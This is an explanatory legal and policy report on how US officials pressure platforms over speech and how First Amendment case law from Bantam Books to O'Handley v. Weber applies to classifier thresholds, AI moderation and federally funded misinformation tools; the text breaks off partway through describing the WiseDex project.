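# Government pressure on platforms and the limits of state-steered AI moderation in United States law

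## Who controls a platform's moderation system, and where a government can act on it

Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on a private company to do something the officials cannot, or do not wish to, order by law. In the United States the word now mostly refers to pressure over speech. For example, a White House aide, a state regulator or a senator might press a social media company to take down posts that no law forbids, or to leave up posts that the company would rather remove. Officials of both parties have done this, and each party has accused the other of it. The limits come mainly from the First Amendment, which bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and from a line of court cases that began in 1963 with a case about a Rhode Island commission's warnings to book distributors.

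A book distributor could pull a title by hand, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed millions of items every day in December 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). At that scale, software does much of the sorting. An official who wants less of some kind of speech online therefore needs the company to change how its software sorts content, which can happen at several points in the system.

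### From written policy to removal

Moderation starts with a written policy that defines what the platform will act on. If a platform bans false claims about vaccines, somebody has to decide whether the ban covers a joke, a claim that doctors still dispute, or a mother's account of her child's fever after an injection. People then apply the policy to a large set of posts and label each one as violating or not. Those labelled posts train a moderation classifier, a model that learns the statistical patterns that distinguish violating posts from the rest. The classifier gives each new post a score, say between 0 and 1, which the platform can use to remove the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it for review.

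A classifier's score affects a post only when a separate system acts on it. In Meta's (2022) description of its system, one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and separate enforcement technology determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. That second step depends on a threshold, the score above which the classifier's output triggers an action, and a platform can set several. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. The reviewers' decisions then become labelled examples for further training.

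Alongside the classifier, platforms run matching systems that look for copies of content they have already found. Meta's software acts on a new post if it matches, or nearly matches, a known violation. This works well against viral copies but badly against small edits. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. Software may treat all three alike, even though a person would see the difference at once.

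Large language models have started to shorten this chain because they can work directly from the policy text. Meta reported in May 2025 that it was training such models on its written policy, the Community Standards, and using the models to clear harmless posts out of review queues. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) described a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", with people still writing the policies, training the models and making the hardest decisions. In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta would shift more of its human review to language models by the end of the year.

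Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the *Guardian* the new systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta responded that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be right, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy on hard cases, which are common in political speech, gets worse.

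### What happens when a threshold moves

In a hypothetical example, a misinformation classifier scores 100,000 posts, of which 5,000 are false and 95,000 are true. We assume for now that everyone agrees on which are which. The platform removes every post that scores above 0.9 and is considering lowering that threshold to 0.7.

| Threshold | Posts removed | False posts removed | True posts removed | False posts left up |
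|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 3,100 |
| 0.7 | 4,000 | 3,500 | 500 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 removes 1,600 more false posts and 400 more true ones. Total mistakes fall from 3,200 to 2,000, so anyone who weighs all mistakes equally would lower it. But removing a true post affects its author, while leaving a false one up affects its readers. Suppose removing a true post is *w* times as bad as leaving a false one up. The harm is then 3,100 + 100*w* at 0.9 and 1,500 + 500*w* at 0.7, and the two are equal when *w* is 4. Someone who puts *w* above 4 should keep the threshold at 0.9, and someone who puts it below 4 should prefer 0.7.

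The classifier does not determine *w*. More data or a better model would reduce errors, but as long as any remain, somebody has to decide how bad each kind is. That is a value judgement, even when it is recorded as a number in a settings file. A platform willing to pay human reviewers can rely less on that number by sending them the 2,000 posts that score between 0.7 and 0.9, but the reviewers then have to make the same judgement one post at a time.

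The usual measures of quality can hide this. In the example, *precision*, the share of removed posts that really were false, drops from 95 percent to 87.5 percent. *Recall*, the share of false posts that the system catches, rises from 38 percent to 70 percent. *Accuracy*, the share of all posts that the system sorts correctly, rises from 96.8 percent to 98 percent, but a program that removed nothing would score 95 percent. Kayyali warns lawmakers that a platform can call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several things. Real figures need the same care. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025 at under 0.1 percent of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. For the same quarter, The Post Millennial relayed Meta's figure that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook were correct, so almost one removal in ten could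 have been mistaken.

Meta has moved its thresholds in the opposite direction from the example. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". At the end of 2024 the company had estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Over the same months the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Meta also switched off some faulty systems and added layers of review, so these changes can't be attributed to the thresholds alone, but they are in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

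### Where an official can push

Officials have the widest reach when they influence how a platform's written policy defines a violation, because changing one sentence affects every later decision under it. They may have this influence without asking for a change. Kayyali reports that the big platforms trained their classifiers for terrorist content on organisations that the United States designates as terrorist, a list without far-right groups, and so probably on a disproportionate amount of Arabic material. A US foreign-policy decision thus became part of what the software treated as a violation. Documents leaked from Facebook in 2020 showed its terrorism classifiers wrongly deleting non-violent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. The list is unlikely to be the whole cause, because moderation software also does worse in many languages that do not use Latin script.

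A government can act less visibly through the labels used to train the model. When a health agency tells a platform's labellers that a claim is false, they label it as violating, and the model later does the same to whatever it finds similar. A government can also pay for the labelling. Trained people disagree about labels often enough that Meta, when it checks its own precision, may have two reviewers judge a sample and a third break ties. This disagreement leaves room for an outside authority to settle doubtful cases.

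Officials can pressure a company to change its threshold without mentioning the threshold or any particular post. If an official demands that the company "do more" about misinformation, an engineer may lower the threshold. In the invented example, this removes 400 true posts, although no official asked for the removal of any of them. The people who wrote those posts would find it very hard to learn why they were removed. Complaints from officials about censorship can likewise lead the company to raise the threshold.

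The most familiar route is a single request, in which an official sends the company a link and asks it to review the content. Some countries back such requests with law. Meta restricted more than 84 million items in Indonesia in the second half of 2024, mostly gambling content, because local law required it. Meta also publishes counts of the requests it receives from European Union governments. An American official who flags a lawful post has no such law to rely on, and the platform can refuse. If the platform agrees, its matching system may apply the decision to every near-copy of the post.

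The choice of supplier comes before all of these. Many organisations do not build their own classifiers or language models, so a government can influence which ones get built by funding their development, and which ones succeed commercially through its own purchases.

These routes differ in how much evidence they leave. Flagging a link leaves an email, but if a platform lowers a threshold after an angry hearing, outsiders can find almost nothing to connect the change to the hearing. In *Jawboning against Speech*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Duffield (2022) argues that the scale and opacity of moderation make government influence hard to detect and easy to exert. One user's posts are worth next to nothing to a large platform, while a new regulation could cost it a great deal, so even a vague threat may be enough to get posts removed.

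### Private companies, false speech and the government's own voice

The First Amendment restricts only *state action*, meaning conduct for which the government is legally responsible. In the autumn of 2026, the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Donald Trump, and a Senate candidate in Florida faced restrictions on Meta's platforms. Meta blamed errors in its systems, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). If Meta acted alone, neither has a First Amendment claim against it, even if the restrictions were deliberate. A private company may remove posts for political reasons, and its choices about what to carry can count as protected speech. The First Amendment may apply, however, if an official threatened the company into acting.

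False speech has more legal protection than many people expect. American law punishes some kinds of false statement, such as fraud, defamation and perjury, but it has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. Duffield applies this principle to twelve social media accounts that a campaign group had blamed for most of the anti-vaccine misinformation online, concluding that the Constitution protected their claims even though they were almost certainly false. A misinformation classifier therefore mostly removes speech that a platform may remove but the government could not ban. Officials who believe that such speech causes deaths have a strong reason to turn to the platform.

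A government can openly express its own views and need not be neutral. A health department, for example, can advertise a vaccine without giving equal time to opponents. In testimony to a Senate committee, the First Amendment scholar Volokh (2025) gave examples of requests to withhold speech that he thought officials could lawfully make. A security official might ask a newspaper to delay a story that would expose intelligence sources, or the police might ask a broadcaster not to tip off suspects. An official might also show an editor evidence that an opinion piece is wrong and ask the paper not to run it. The editor may welcome the information and is free to ignore it. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, the law professor Lakier argues that some official pressure also serves democracy by helping to keep powerful, profit-seeking media and technology companies responsive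 to public concerns.

A company may hear an order when an official meant, or claims to have meant, a request. Volokh compares the company to a worker whose employer gives an opinion about trade unions, because people who depend on a speaker listen for hints. Courts therefore have to separate persuasion, which the First Amendment allows, from coercion, which is official conduct that can reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action.

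### Regulator, speaker, funder, buyer

A government can meet a moderation system in four roles, and the law treats each differently.

- As a regulator, it may make and enforce rules for companies, but may not use that power, or the threat of it, to suppress protected speech.
- As a speaker, it may argue, criticise and ask, as long as no threat comes with the request.
- As a funder, it may choose which projects to pay for, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside the project.
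- As a buyer, it may specify the product it wants and pick among sellers, but generally may not take business away from a contractor as punishment for protected speech.

Officials often hold several of these roles at once, though the roles are easy to tell apart in theory. The episode that made "jawboning" a familiar word is a good example.

In April 1962 United States Steel raised its prices by about $6 a ton, days after the steelworkers' union signed a modest wage agreement that the White House had encouraged to keep prices steady. Most of the other large producers followed within a day. In *News Conference 30, April 11, 1962*, President Kennedy (1962) called the increases an "irresponsible defiance of the public interest". He conceded that price decisions "are and ought to be freely and privately made", but also told reporters that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission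 were examining the increases, that the Defense Department was reviewing its purchasing, and that members of Congress were planning inquiries. Within a couple of days, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *JFK and Steel Bush and Oil*, the Pentagon gave a steel order for three submarines to Lukens Steel, which had not raised its prices; several suppliers, including U.S. Steel, would normally have shared it. U.S. Steel withdrew its increase on 13 April, according to JFK+50's *BIG STEEL COMPANIES THREATEN U.S. ECONOMIC STABILITY* (2019).

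Kennedy had acted as speaker, regulator and buyer within three days. It is hard to say which role swayed the company, or whether competition from the holdouts would have swayed it anyway.

According to the legal scholar Paul Verkuil, whom Lakier cites, this clash brought "jawboning" into the political vocabulary. The word may be older. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Duffield quotes, traced it to the price-control office of the Second World War, which at first had no legal power over violators and could only scold them. Merriam-Webster's *Jawbone*, however, dates the first known use of the verb to 1965, three years after the steel clash. The word is a joking reference to the biblical Samson, who killed a thousand men with the jawbone of an ass.

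The dispute was over steel prices, not speech, so the First Amendment played no part in it. The following year, the Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to official pressure against book distributors.

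## Informal censorship in the courts, 1963 to 2023

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) grew out of a national panic over teenage crime. In the 1950s many Americans blamed comics, paperbacks and films for it, but officials could rarely ban them. As Lakier recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1948 that lurid crime magazines deserve the same protection as the best literature. In 1957 it put obscenity outside the First Amendment, but defined the term too narrowly to cover most of what worried parents. Prosecution was also slow. A New York police captain told Congress in 1952 that he could arrest a seller and seize the stock, but the criminal court would then take months to finish the case.

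Police, prosecutors and special commissions across the country turned to informal requests. They wrote to booksellers about titles they considered unsuitable and previewed films to suggest cuts to cinema owners. Sometimes they mentioned prosecution, and sometimes they only offered an opinion. Sellers nearly always complied either way, so prosecutors rarely had to bring a case.

### The Rhode Island commission

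Rhode Island's legislature created its Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth in 1956. The members reviewed books and magazines, voted on whether each was fit for minors, and sent booksellers notices listing the 106 titles they had rejected. Lakier reports that the commission thanked recipients in these notices for their "cooperation" in removing the titles. It added that the local police chief had the same list and that the state's Attorney General would act for it "in case of non-compliance". A few days later, police visited some of the recipients to ask what they had done. The commission could not prosecute anyone itself, but most sellers pulled the books, often at once. In its 1960 annual report, the commission took most of the credit for the "new look" of the state's newsstands.

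Four publishers of listed books challenged the commission in state court. They won at trial on the First Amendment question, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling. It reasoned that a distributor was free to ignore the notices and had "nothing to fear except prosecution", which was no real fear if the books were not obscene. The court therefore considered any decision to withdraw a book voluntary.

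The US Supreme Court disagreed. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that a distributor could ignore a notice without breaking the law. But he looked at what the notices did in practice, writing that "People do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The commission had phrased the notices "virtually as orders", the distributor had reasonably read them that way, police visits had followed, and the books had stopped circulating. Brennan called this a *prior restraint*, meaning that officials had suppressed speech before any court had found it unlawful. He saw the system's main vice as letting the commission suppress books without proving to a judge that they were obscene, as a prosecutor would have to do.

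The Court never checked whether any of the listed titles was obscene, and Justice John Marshall Harlan II complained about this in his dissent. He thought the majority had given too little weight to the fight against juvenile delinquency. He also thought a distributor who believed in a book could defend it in court, and he called having to do so "one of the painful obligations of citizenship".

Brennan's opinion still allowed police to talk privately to a distributor before any case began, if they really meant to help the distributor obey the law. The Authors League of America had asked the Court to forbid every official blacklist, with or without a threat, arguing that shops would drop the listed books anyway. The Court did not adopt that broader rule. After *Bantam Books*, a judge had to decide from the facts whether an official had been advising or coercing.

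Descriptions of the ruling still differ. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* describes it as a procedural decision requiring states that set up a mechanism to declare books obscene to include adequate safeguards. That is a fair account of part of the opinion, since Brennan noted that courts tolerate a prior restraint only under close judicial supervision. Lakier emphasizes the commission's purpose, a reading that extends the ruling far beyond obscenity boards.

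### Why intermediaries give way

A bookseller is a *speech intermediary*, a business that carries other people's speech. A 1954 law-review comment, which Lakier quotes, explained why such a business rarely fights a police request. A bookseller carries many titles and makes little from any one of them. Rivals face the same request, so the bookseller loses no customers to them by agreeing. A bookseller who refuses risks a fine, a short jail term and a reputation for corrupting children.

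Suppose an intermediary earns *v* from carrying an item, and refusing an official's request to drop it brings a probability *p* of losing *L*. A firm that cares only about money drops the item whenever *pL* is greater than *v*. For example, suppose a radio station earns $100 from playing a certain song and has a licence worth $1 million. Such a firm should drop the song if it sees more than a one in 10,000 chance of losing the licence. The calculation does not include what the song is worth to its writer or to the people who want to hear it.

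In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, issued a public notice warning that songs that "promote or glorify the use of illegal drugs" could raise questions about a station's licence. A few weeks later one of its bureaus gave broadcasters a list of 22 songs with "so-called drug-oriented" lyrics. Stations across the country stopped playing them, although the FCC had taken no other action. Some went further and dropped everything by certain artists. This makes sense if a station loses almost nothing by dropping another song and doesn't know exactly what the regulator dislikes. The FCC's chairman told a congressional hearing that he would probably vote to take away a station's licence if it played a song that the whole commission thought promoted drugs.

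Companies resist harder when the demand affects their main business. Lakier notes that the steel producers that gave in to President Kennedy in 1962 raised their prices again within a year, because low prices cost them money on everything they sold. Intermediaries can resist too. Lakier points out that large social media companies turned down many federal requests during the Covid-19 pandemic. A very large company may doubt that the official can hurt it, which makes *p* small.

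### Intent or force

The Supreme Court did not decide another case of this kind for six decades, and the lower courts came to apply different tests. Lakier sorts their decisions into two lines. In one, judges asked whether the official meant to suppress speech by a threat and whether the recipient would reasonably have perceived a threat. We call this the *intent test*. In the other, they also asked whether the threat was strong enough to leave the recipient no real choice. We call this the *force test*.

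Under the intent test, an official could lose without making a threat. In 1968 a federal court ruled against New York City's police commissioner, who had posted uniformed officers all day in shops that sold racy books. The officers asked for nothing and refused to explain themselves, but sales at some shops fell by half. The commissioner claimed to be looking for under-the-counter sales of illegal pornography. But uniformed officers were unlikely to catch secret sales, and the judge concluded that the commissioner wanted to frighten customers away.

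A claim could also proceed against an official who had no direct power over the business. In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), a religious group rented billboards on Staten Island for an anti-gay message. The borough president, Guy Molinari, wrote to the billboard company that such intolerance was "not welcome in our Borough" and reminded it of the "substantial economic benefits" it drew from its billboards there. The company took the signs down. Molinari had no authority over the company, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, let the suit continue. It held that a jury could find an implied threat in the letter because the company might reasonably fear that he would use whatever influence he had.

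The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, decided a case in each line within four years. In 1980 it held that a threat could violate the First Amendment even if the target had stood firm, since otherwise people would lose their protection by resisting. It took a much narrower view in *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984). A borough official had written to Citibank, politely suggesting that it remove some unsightly billboards from land it owned and mentioning costlier "legal procedures" if it did not. Citibank hoped to develop the 150-acre site and would need the borough council's approval. A bank manager testified that staying in the council's "good graces" was one reason for ending the billboard company's lease. The court still threw out the suit. The council could threaten only civil proceedings under a zoning rule that nobody had drafted yet, and it had sent letters rather than police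 officers, as Rhode Island had done.

*Penthouse v. Meese* (1991) came closer to the facts of *Bantam Books*. A Justice Department commission on pornography wrote to 7-Eleven and other large retailers that a witness had named them as sellers of pornography, and that they could respond before it published a list of distributors. Many, including 7-Eleven, stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*, and some allegedly pulled *Cosmopolitan* for a while. The appeals court in Washington found no violation, because the commission had not threatened prosecution and had no power to prosecute. Rhode Island's commission had also lacked that power, but the judges reasoned that its legal duty to investigate obscenity and recommend prosecutions made the threat behind its notices genuine. Lakier finds this hard to reconcile with Brennan's opinion, in which he objected to the notices precisely because they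 would probably never lead to a trial.

### How "significant encouragement" came in

The force test became stricter when judges borrowed from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a Supreme Court case about private nursing homes, not speech. The homes decided whether to discharge or transfer patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and government rules gave them financial reasons to decide one way or the other. The Court had to determine whether those rules made the decisions the state's own, so that the Constitution applied to them.

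The Court answered no, because the homes had relied on professional standards that the state did not set. It said that a state is generally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercive power or gave such "significant encouragement" that "the choice must in law be deemed to be that of the State". *Significant encouragement* therefore means more than ordinary encouragement; it is an inducement so strong that the law treats a private decision as the state's own.

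Judges use the *Blum* standard to decide when to treat a private company, such as a nursing home or a platform, as the government. In most jawboning cases, however, the plaintiff's complaint is that an official made a threat, which is an act of government whatever the company does next. If a judge applies *Blum* anyway, the plaintiff has to show that the company had practically no choice, and nearly every threat becomes lawful.

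*Abu-Jamal v. National Public Radio* (1997) concerned commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, an activist on death row for killing a police officer. National Public Radio (NPR) had planned to broadcast them in 1994 but cancelled just before the first was to air. Abu-Jamal alleged that members of Congress had threatened NPR's federal funding, and Senator Bob Dole later boasted in the Senate that without Congress the public would have heard Abu-Jamal. The judge was prepared to assume that the threats were meant to stop the broadcasts and had worked, but still ruled against Abu-Jamal because NPR could have refused. No single member had legal control over NPR, and Congress as a whole supplied only a small part of its money. Lakier observes that the distributor in *Bantam Books* could have refused too.

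### Backpage under both tests

Backpage.com was a classified advertising website with an "adult" section. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, wanted to close that section because he believed it fed prostitution and child trafficking. Since 2009 his officers had answered Backpage advertisements in more than 800 sting operations and made an arrest every time. But a federal law, Section 230, protects websites from liability as publishers of what their users post, and Dart had already lost a suit against a similar site, Craigslist.

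In June 2015 Sheriff Dart wrote on official letterhead to the chief executives and directors of Visa and MasterCard, which handled payments for Backpage, asking them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards on sites like it. A staff memo had recommended reminding the companies of their own legal exposure, and the letter cited the federal money-laundering statute and asked for the name of a contact person within a week. The next day Dart's spokesman told Visa that the tone of an upcoming press conference would change considerably if the company cut ties with Backpage that night. One Visa employee wrote to another that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". Within days neither card worked anywhere on the site, including in the sections for jobs and flats.

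Backpage asked for a *preliminary injunction*, a court order that restrains a party while the case is being decided. The trial judge refused it in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (Tharp, 2015). Three months later, an appeals court reversed that decision in one of the clearest applications of the intent test (Posner, 2015). The table applies both tests to the main facts. The right-hand column is a prediction based on *R.C. Maxwell*, *Penthouse* and *Abu-Jamal*.

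| Fact | Intent test | Force test |
|---|---|---|
| The sheriff cited a criminal law | Suggests a threat | Weak, since he could not prosecute under it |
| His staff planned to remind the companies of their liability | Strong evidence of purpose | Shows nothing about strength |
| Visa and MasterCard had over $22 billion in combined revenue | Matters little | They could afford to refuse |
| A Visa executive denied feeling threatened | Matters little if a reasonable reader would see a threat | Suggests a free choice |
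| Likely result | The sheriff loses | The sheriff wins |

The prediction is not certain. Dart's letter mentioned a crime, while the letter in *Penthouse* did not. He also urged the FBI and the postal inspectors to investigate Backpage's other ways of taking payment, so a referral was a real possibility. Still, two of the world's largest payment companies could plainly choose whether to obey a county sheriff, and under the force test that would probably have been enough.

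Posner thought the card companies' size made them easier to pressure. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was about $135 million. Even if the card companies had kept all of it, it would have been about 0.6 percent of their own revenue, and they actually kept far less. They had to weigh that income against bad publicity and the chance, however small, of an investigation. The radio stations had made the same calculation in 1971.

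Tharp had based his ruling on a different question, causation. He accepted that a jury could see an implied threat in the letter, though only just. But he found no proof that the companies had acted because of the threat rather than the sheriff's information and moral criticism. American Express had barred its cards from the adult section in April without hearing from Dart. MasterCard had been discussing Backpage since March, and on 23 June, six days before the letter, one of the banks that handled its Backpage payments had decided to drop the site at the end of July.

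Posner replied that everyone had known for years what Backpage sold, so new information could not explain the sudden break. He also warned that under Tharp's approach, no one could ever prove coercion if an official coupled a threat with a moral denunciation, because the company would naturally claim to have acted on principle. The internal emails support Posner about Visa. His case is weaker for MasterCard, where the letter seems to have sped up a break that had already begun, and his opinion does not discuss the bank's decision of 23 June. This weakness hardly matters on Posner's view of the law, because a court can forbid a threat even if the target ignores it.

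The court's injunction was narrow. Dart could still denounce Backpage, but he could not threaten payment companies with sanctions for serving it, and he had to send them a copy of the order.

### The case for each test

The intent test fits what we know about intermediaries. If a mild threat is enough to get a song or a billboard removed, a rule that forbids only overwhelming threats will miss most of the censorship. Such a rule also has a perverse effect: the wealthier the intermediary, the easier it is for the official to defend the threat, even though somebody else loses the chance to speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, supported Backpage partly because web hosts, internet providers and payment companies have so much power over whether people can speak online.

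The opposing concern is elected officials' freedom to speak. A mayor or senator always has some power in reserve, such as a vote on a budget or a friend in the prosecutor's office. If judges may infer a threat from that power, a politician who criticizes a magazine could be sued whenever a shop stops selling it. The judges in *Penthouse* feared that officials would be "virtually immobilized". Daphne Keller, a platform-law scholar whom Lakier cites, adds that voters elect politicians to push for their stated policies, so it would be odd if politicians had to stop talking about those policies once in office. The force test also protects companies' freedom. The *R.C. Maxwell* judges pointed out that businesses often respond to local opinion, and that private choice would shrink if every such response had to meet constitutional standards.

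Some judges also thought that regulators need to apply some pressure to do their job. In the mid-1970s the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence out of the early evening, warning of hearings or tougher licence rules. A trial judge found this unconstitutional, although the networks' executives testified that they had decided for themselves. The appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979, remarking that this was perhaps only "jawboning of the type often praised as effective leadership". It sent the question to the FCC, which cleared its former chairman in 1983, and that outcome gives some reason to doubt that such questions should be left to regulators.

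Supporters of the intent test can partly answer the worry about elected officials, because the test allows criticism that carries no threat. In 1999 the Second Circuit held that legislators were entitled to criticise a security company in public and urge an agency not to give it a contract. Cases are harder when the threat is itself ordinary politics. Suppose a senator says platforms should lose their Section 230 protection unless they remove medical falsehoods. Proposing laws is a senator's job, and one senator cannot pass a law alone, yet a platform may take the statement as a demand backed by a threat. The senator would almost certainly be safe under the force test, but under the intent test the outcome depends on how a judge reads the senator's purpose, so a cautious politician may say less than the Constitution allows.

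This is a good reason for judges to require clear evidence of a threat, but a weaker one for requiring that the threat also be irresistible. Under that second requirement, the judge in *Abu-Jamal* was willing to assume that a deliberate threat had worked, and still found nothing unlawful.

### A tweet in a reporting channel

In the late 2010s people began suing over posts that social media companies had taken down, and courts applied both tests to these suits. In 2022 a California court dismissed a suit by the Informed Consent Action Network, a vaccine-sceptical group whose videos YouTube had removed. The group blamed members of Congress, including Adam Schiff, who had written public letters to the companies and talked of cutting back Section 230. Lakier reports that the judge followed *Abu-Jamal* and held that no individual member had legal control over YouTube.

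*O'Handley v. Weber* involved more routine contact between government and a platform. California had set up an Office of Elections Cybersecurity in 2018 to counter false information about voting. Twitter had a written policy against misleading people about elections, which covered "unverified information about election rigging". Because it could not check every tweet itself, Twitter gave some outsiders a fast reporting channel, the Partner Support Portal. Election officials in at least 38 states and some civil society groups had access.

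On 12 November 2020 Rogan O'Handley, a lawyer and conservative commentator, tweeted "Audit every California ballot" and called election fraud rampant. Five days later, according to his complaint, someone in the California office flagged the tweet through the portal. The message said that he had accused the state of fraud while ignoring that it does audit votes, and that this created "disinformation and distrust". Twitter labelled the claim as disputed, limited what other users could do with the tweet and gave O'Handley a strike. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter adopted a five-strike rule. It suspended O'Handley's account in February, after he received four more strikes for other tweets. He did not accuse the state of flagging any of those four.

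O'Handley sued Twitter and California's Secretary of State, Shirley Weber, and lost against both. The appeals court's opinion in *O'Handley v. Weber* (Watford, 2023) considers the claims against the company and the state separately, which avoids the confusion that *Blum* had caused in earlier cases.

Twitter was not a state actor, because it had applied its own policy under its own user agreement. The office had made "a request with no strings attached", and Twitter "never took its hands off the wheel". O'Handley had not alleged that California helped write the policy. EFF had supported this result, arguing that removing a tweet is an editorial choice and that holding Twitter liable for it would probably violate the company's First Amendment rights.

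The state's flag, however, was plainly an act of government, so Watford had to decide whether it was lawful. He first found that O'Handley had *standing*, the right to sue, which requires an injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court order would remedy. The link between one flag and a suspension three months later had "several twists and turns", but it was enough that Twitter had never disciplined him before the flag. O'Handley lost on the merits. Watford held that an official may ask an intermediary to drop someone's speech as long as the request comes with no threat. He also held that the flag was the state's own speech, even though California had made its point privately to Twitter, and was not *retaliation*, or punishment for protected speech. O'Handley also claimed that the office singled out conservatives, but he could not name a misleading liberal tweet that it had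 let pass.

O'Handley would probably have lost under the intent test as well. The office may have wanted the tweet gone, but its message contained no hint of a penalty. O'Handley argued that any request from an agency with regulatory power is intimidating. Watford answered that this office had no power over Twitter, and that even a regulator may talk to the companies it oversees. To support the second point, he cited a ruling that the Supreme Court rejected a year later in *NRA v. Vullo*. Lakier reads *Vullo* as a victory for the intent test.

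The office boasted that it had flagged nearly 300 posts to Facebook and Twitter and that the companies had promptly removed 98 percent of them. O'Handley took this as a sign that the state was in control, while Watford took it as a sign that the state and the companies were "generally aligned in their missions". The figure fits both readings. To choose between them, one would need to know how often the companies removed similar posts that no official had flagged, or that an ordinary user had flagged. If that rate was also close to 98 percent, the office had merely saved the moderators some searching. If it was much lower, the moderators were deferring to the state's judgement. The case ended before anyone had to produce such data.

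The Supreme Court declined to hear O'Handley's appeal in July 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *O'Handley v. Weber*. That October the Ninth Circuit (2024), which had also decided O'Handley's case, relied on that decision to reject a suit by the conservative group Judicial Watch. YouTube had removed the group's video on election integrity after hearing from the same California office. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about federal requests to platforms in *Missouri v. Biden*.

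Watford left room for a claim based on benefits instead of threats. He wrote that a state provides significant encouragement when its "positive incentives" "overwhelm the private party" and in effect compel it to act. Lakier quotes the phrase as an example of the force test for threats, though Watford's sentence is about rewards. California had offered Twitter nothing for taking down the tweet, so the court did not have to decide how large a reward would amount to compulsion.

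## Public money for misinformation classifiers, 2018 to 2024

While California's election office flagged individual posts, federal agencies spent tens of millions of dollars on tools that others could use to find or rebut false speech. Universities, non-profits and private firms used the money to build software that spotted false claims, detected faked images or rated news sites. In February 2024 House Republicans accused one of these agencies of paying for censorship, and the researchers denied that they had censored anyone.

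### Track F

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, also runs the Convergence Accelerator, a programme that aims to turn research into products people can use within a few years. In 2021 the programme opened Track F, on "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". NSF warned in its funding call that misinformation was undermining the systems Americans use to find work, get an education and assess security threats. The agency chose the topic after asking researchers for ideas and holding workshops, according to its announcement of the awards.

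NSF gave twelve Track F teams $750,000 each in September 2021. A year later it selected six of them for another $5 million each, according to The College Fix's *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*, which cites the House report. The two rounds total $39 million. The $21 million sometimes reported for the first round covers 28 teams, and University of Texas at Austin's *Research collaboration with University of Washington selected for National Science Foundation funding* shows that 16 of them were working on the ocean economy.

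House investigators singled out four projects that had received a combined $13 million. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) gives the amounts for the three universities.

| Project | Lead recipient | NSF money | Planned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiseDex | University of Michigan | $750,000 | A database of false claims for platforms' moderators |
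| Course Correct | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $5.75 million | A dashboard for journalists |
| Co-Insights | Meedan, a non-profit | $5.75 million | Tip lines and claim matching for communities and fact-checkers |
| Search Lit | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $750,000 | Tools that teach people to recognise misinformation |

Only WiseDex was intended mainly for platforms. NSF told Campus Reform in 2021 that it did not partner with platforms directly, though its grant recipients might (*NSF grants nearly $7.5 million to universities developing anti-'misinformation' tools*).

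Under Co-Insights, members of Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities would forward suspicious messages to a tip line and get back a fact-check or an explanation. Software would match each new message to claims that fact-checkers had already examined. NSF (2022) explained in its award sheet that existing tools served these communities badly because they use many languages and less familiar platforms. According to the same sheet, the project also aimed to address "entire categories of harmful information" and not just one claim at a time. Someone would have to define those categories, and a platform that used them could remove far more than fact-checkers had checked.

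### From a policy to a list of claims

The WiseDex team, led by Paul Resnick of the University of Michigan, thought that platforms' policies were too abstract for software to enforce. It set out its plan in *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*, its application for the second round of funding. Platforms tuned their general misinformation models to avoid swamping reviewers with false alarms, so the models missed many violations. Moderators filled some of the gaps by searching for keywords on a few urgent topics, mostly in English. The application cites a sample in which Facebook had failed to label 29 percent of the misinformation in English, 68 percent in Italian and 70 percent in Spanish.

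The team proposed to break each policy down into specific claims that a computer could search for and a person could recognise:

1. Software would gather fact-checks from more than 40 sources. Paid workers would search Twitter and YouTube for suspicious posts that no fact-checker had covered, and the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of academic researchers, would supply a feed of misleading election posts.
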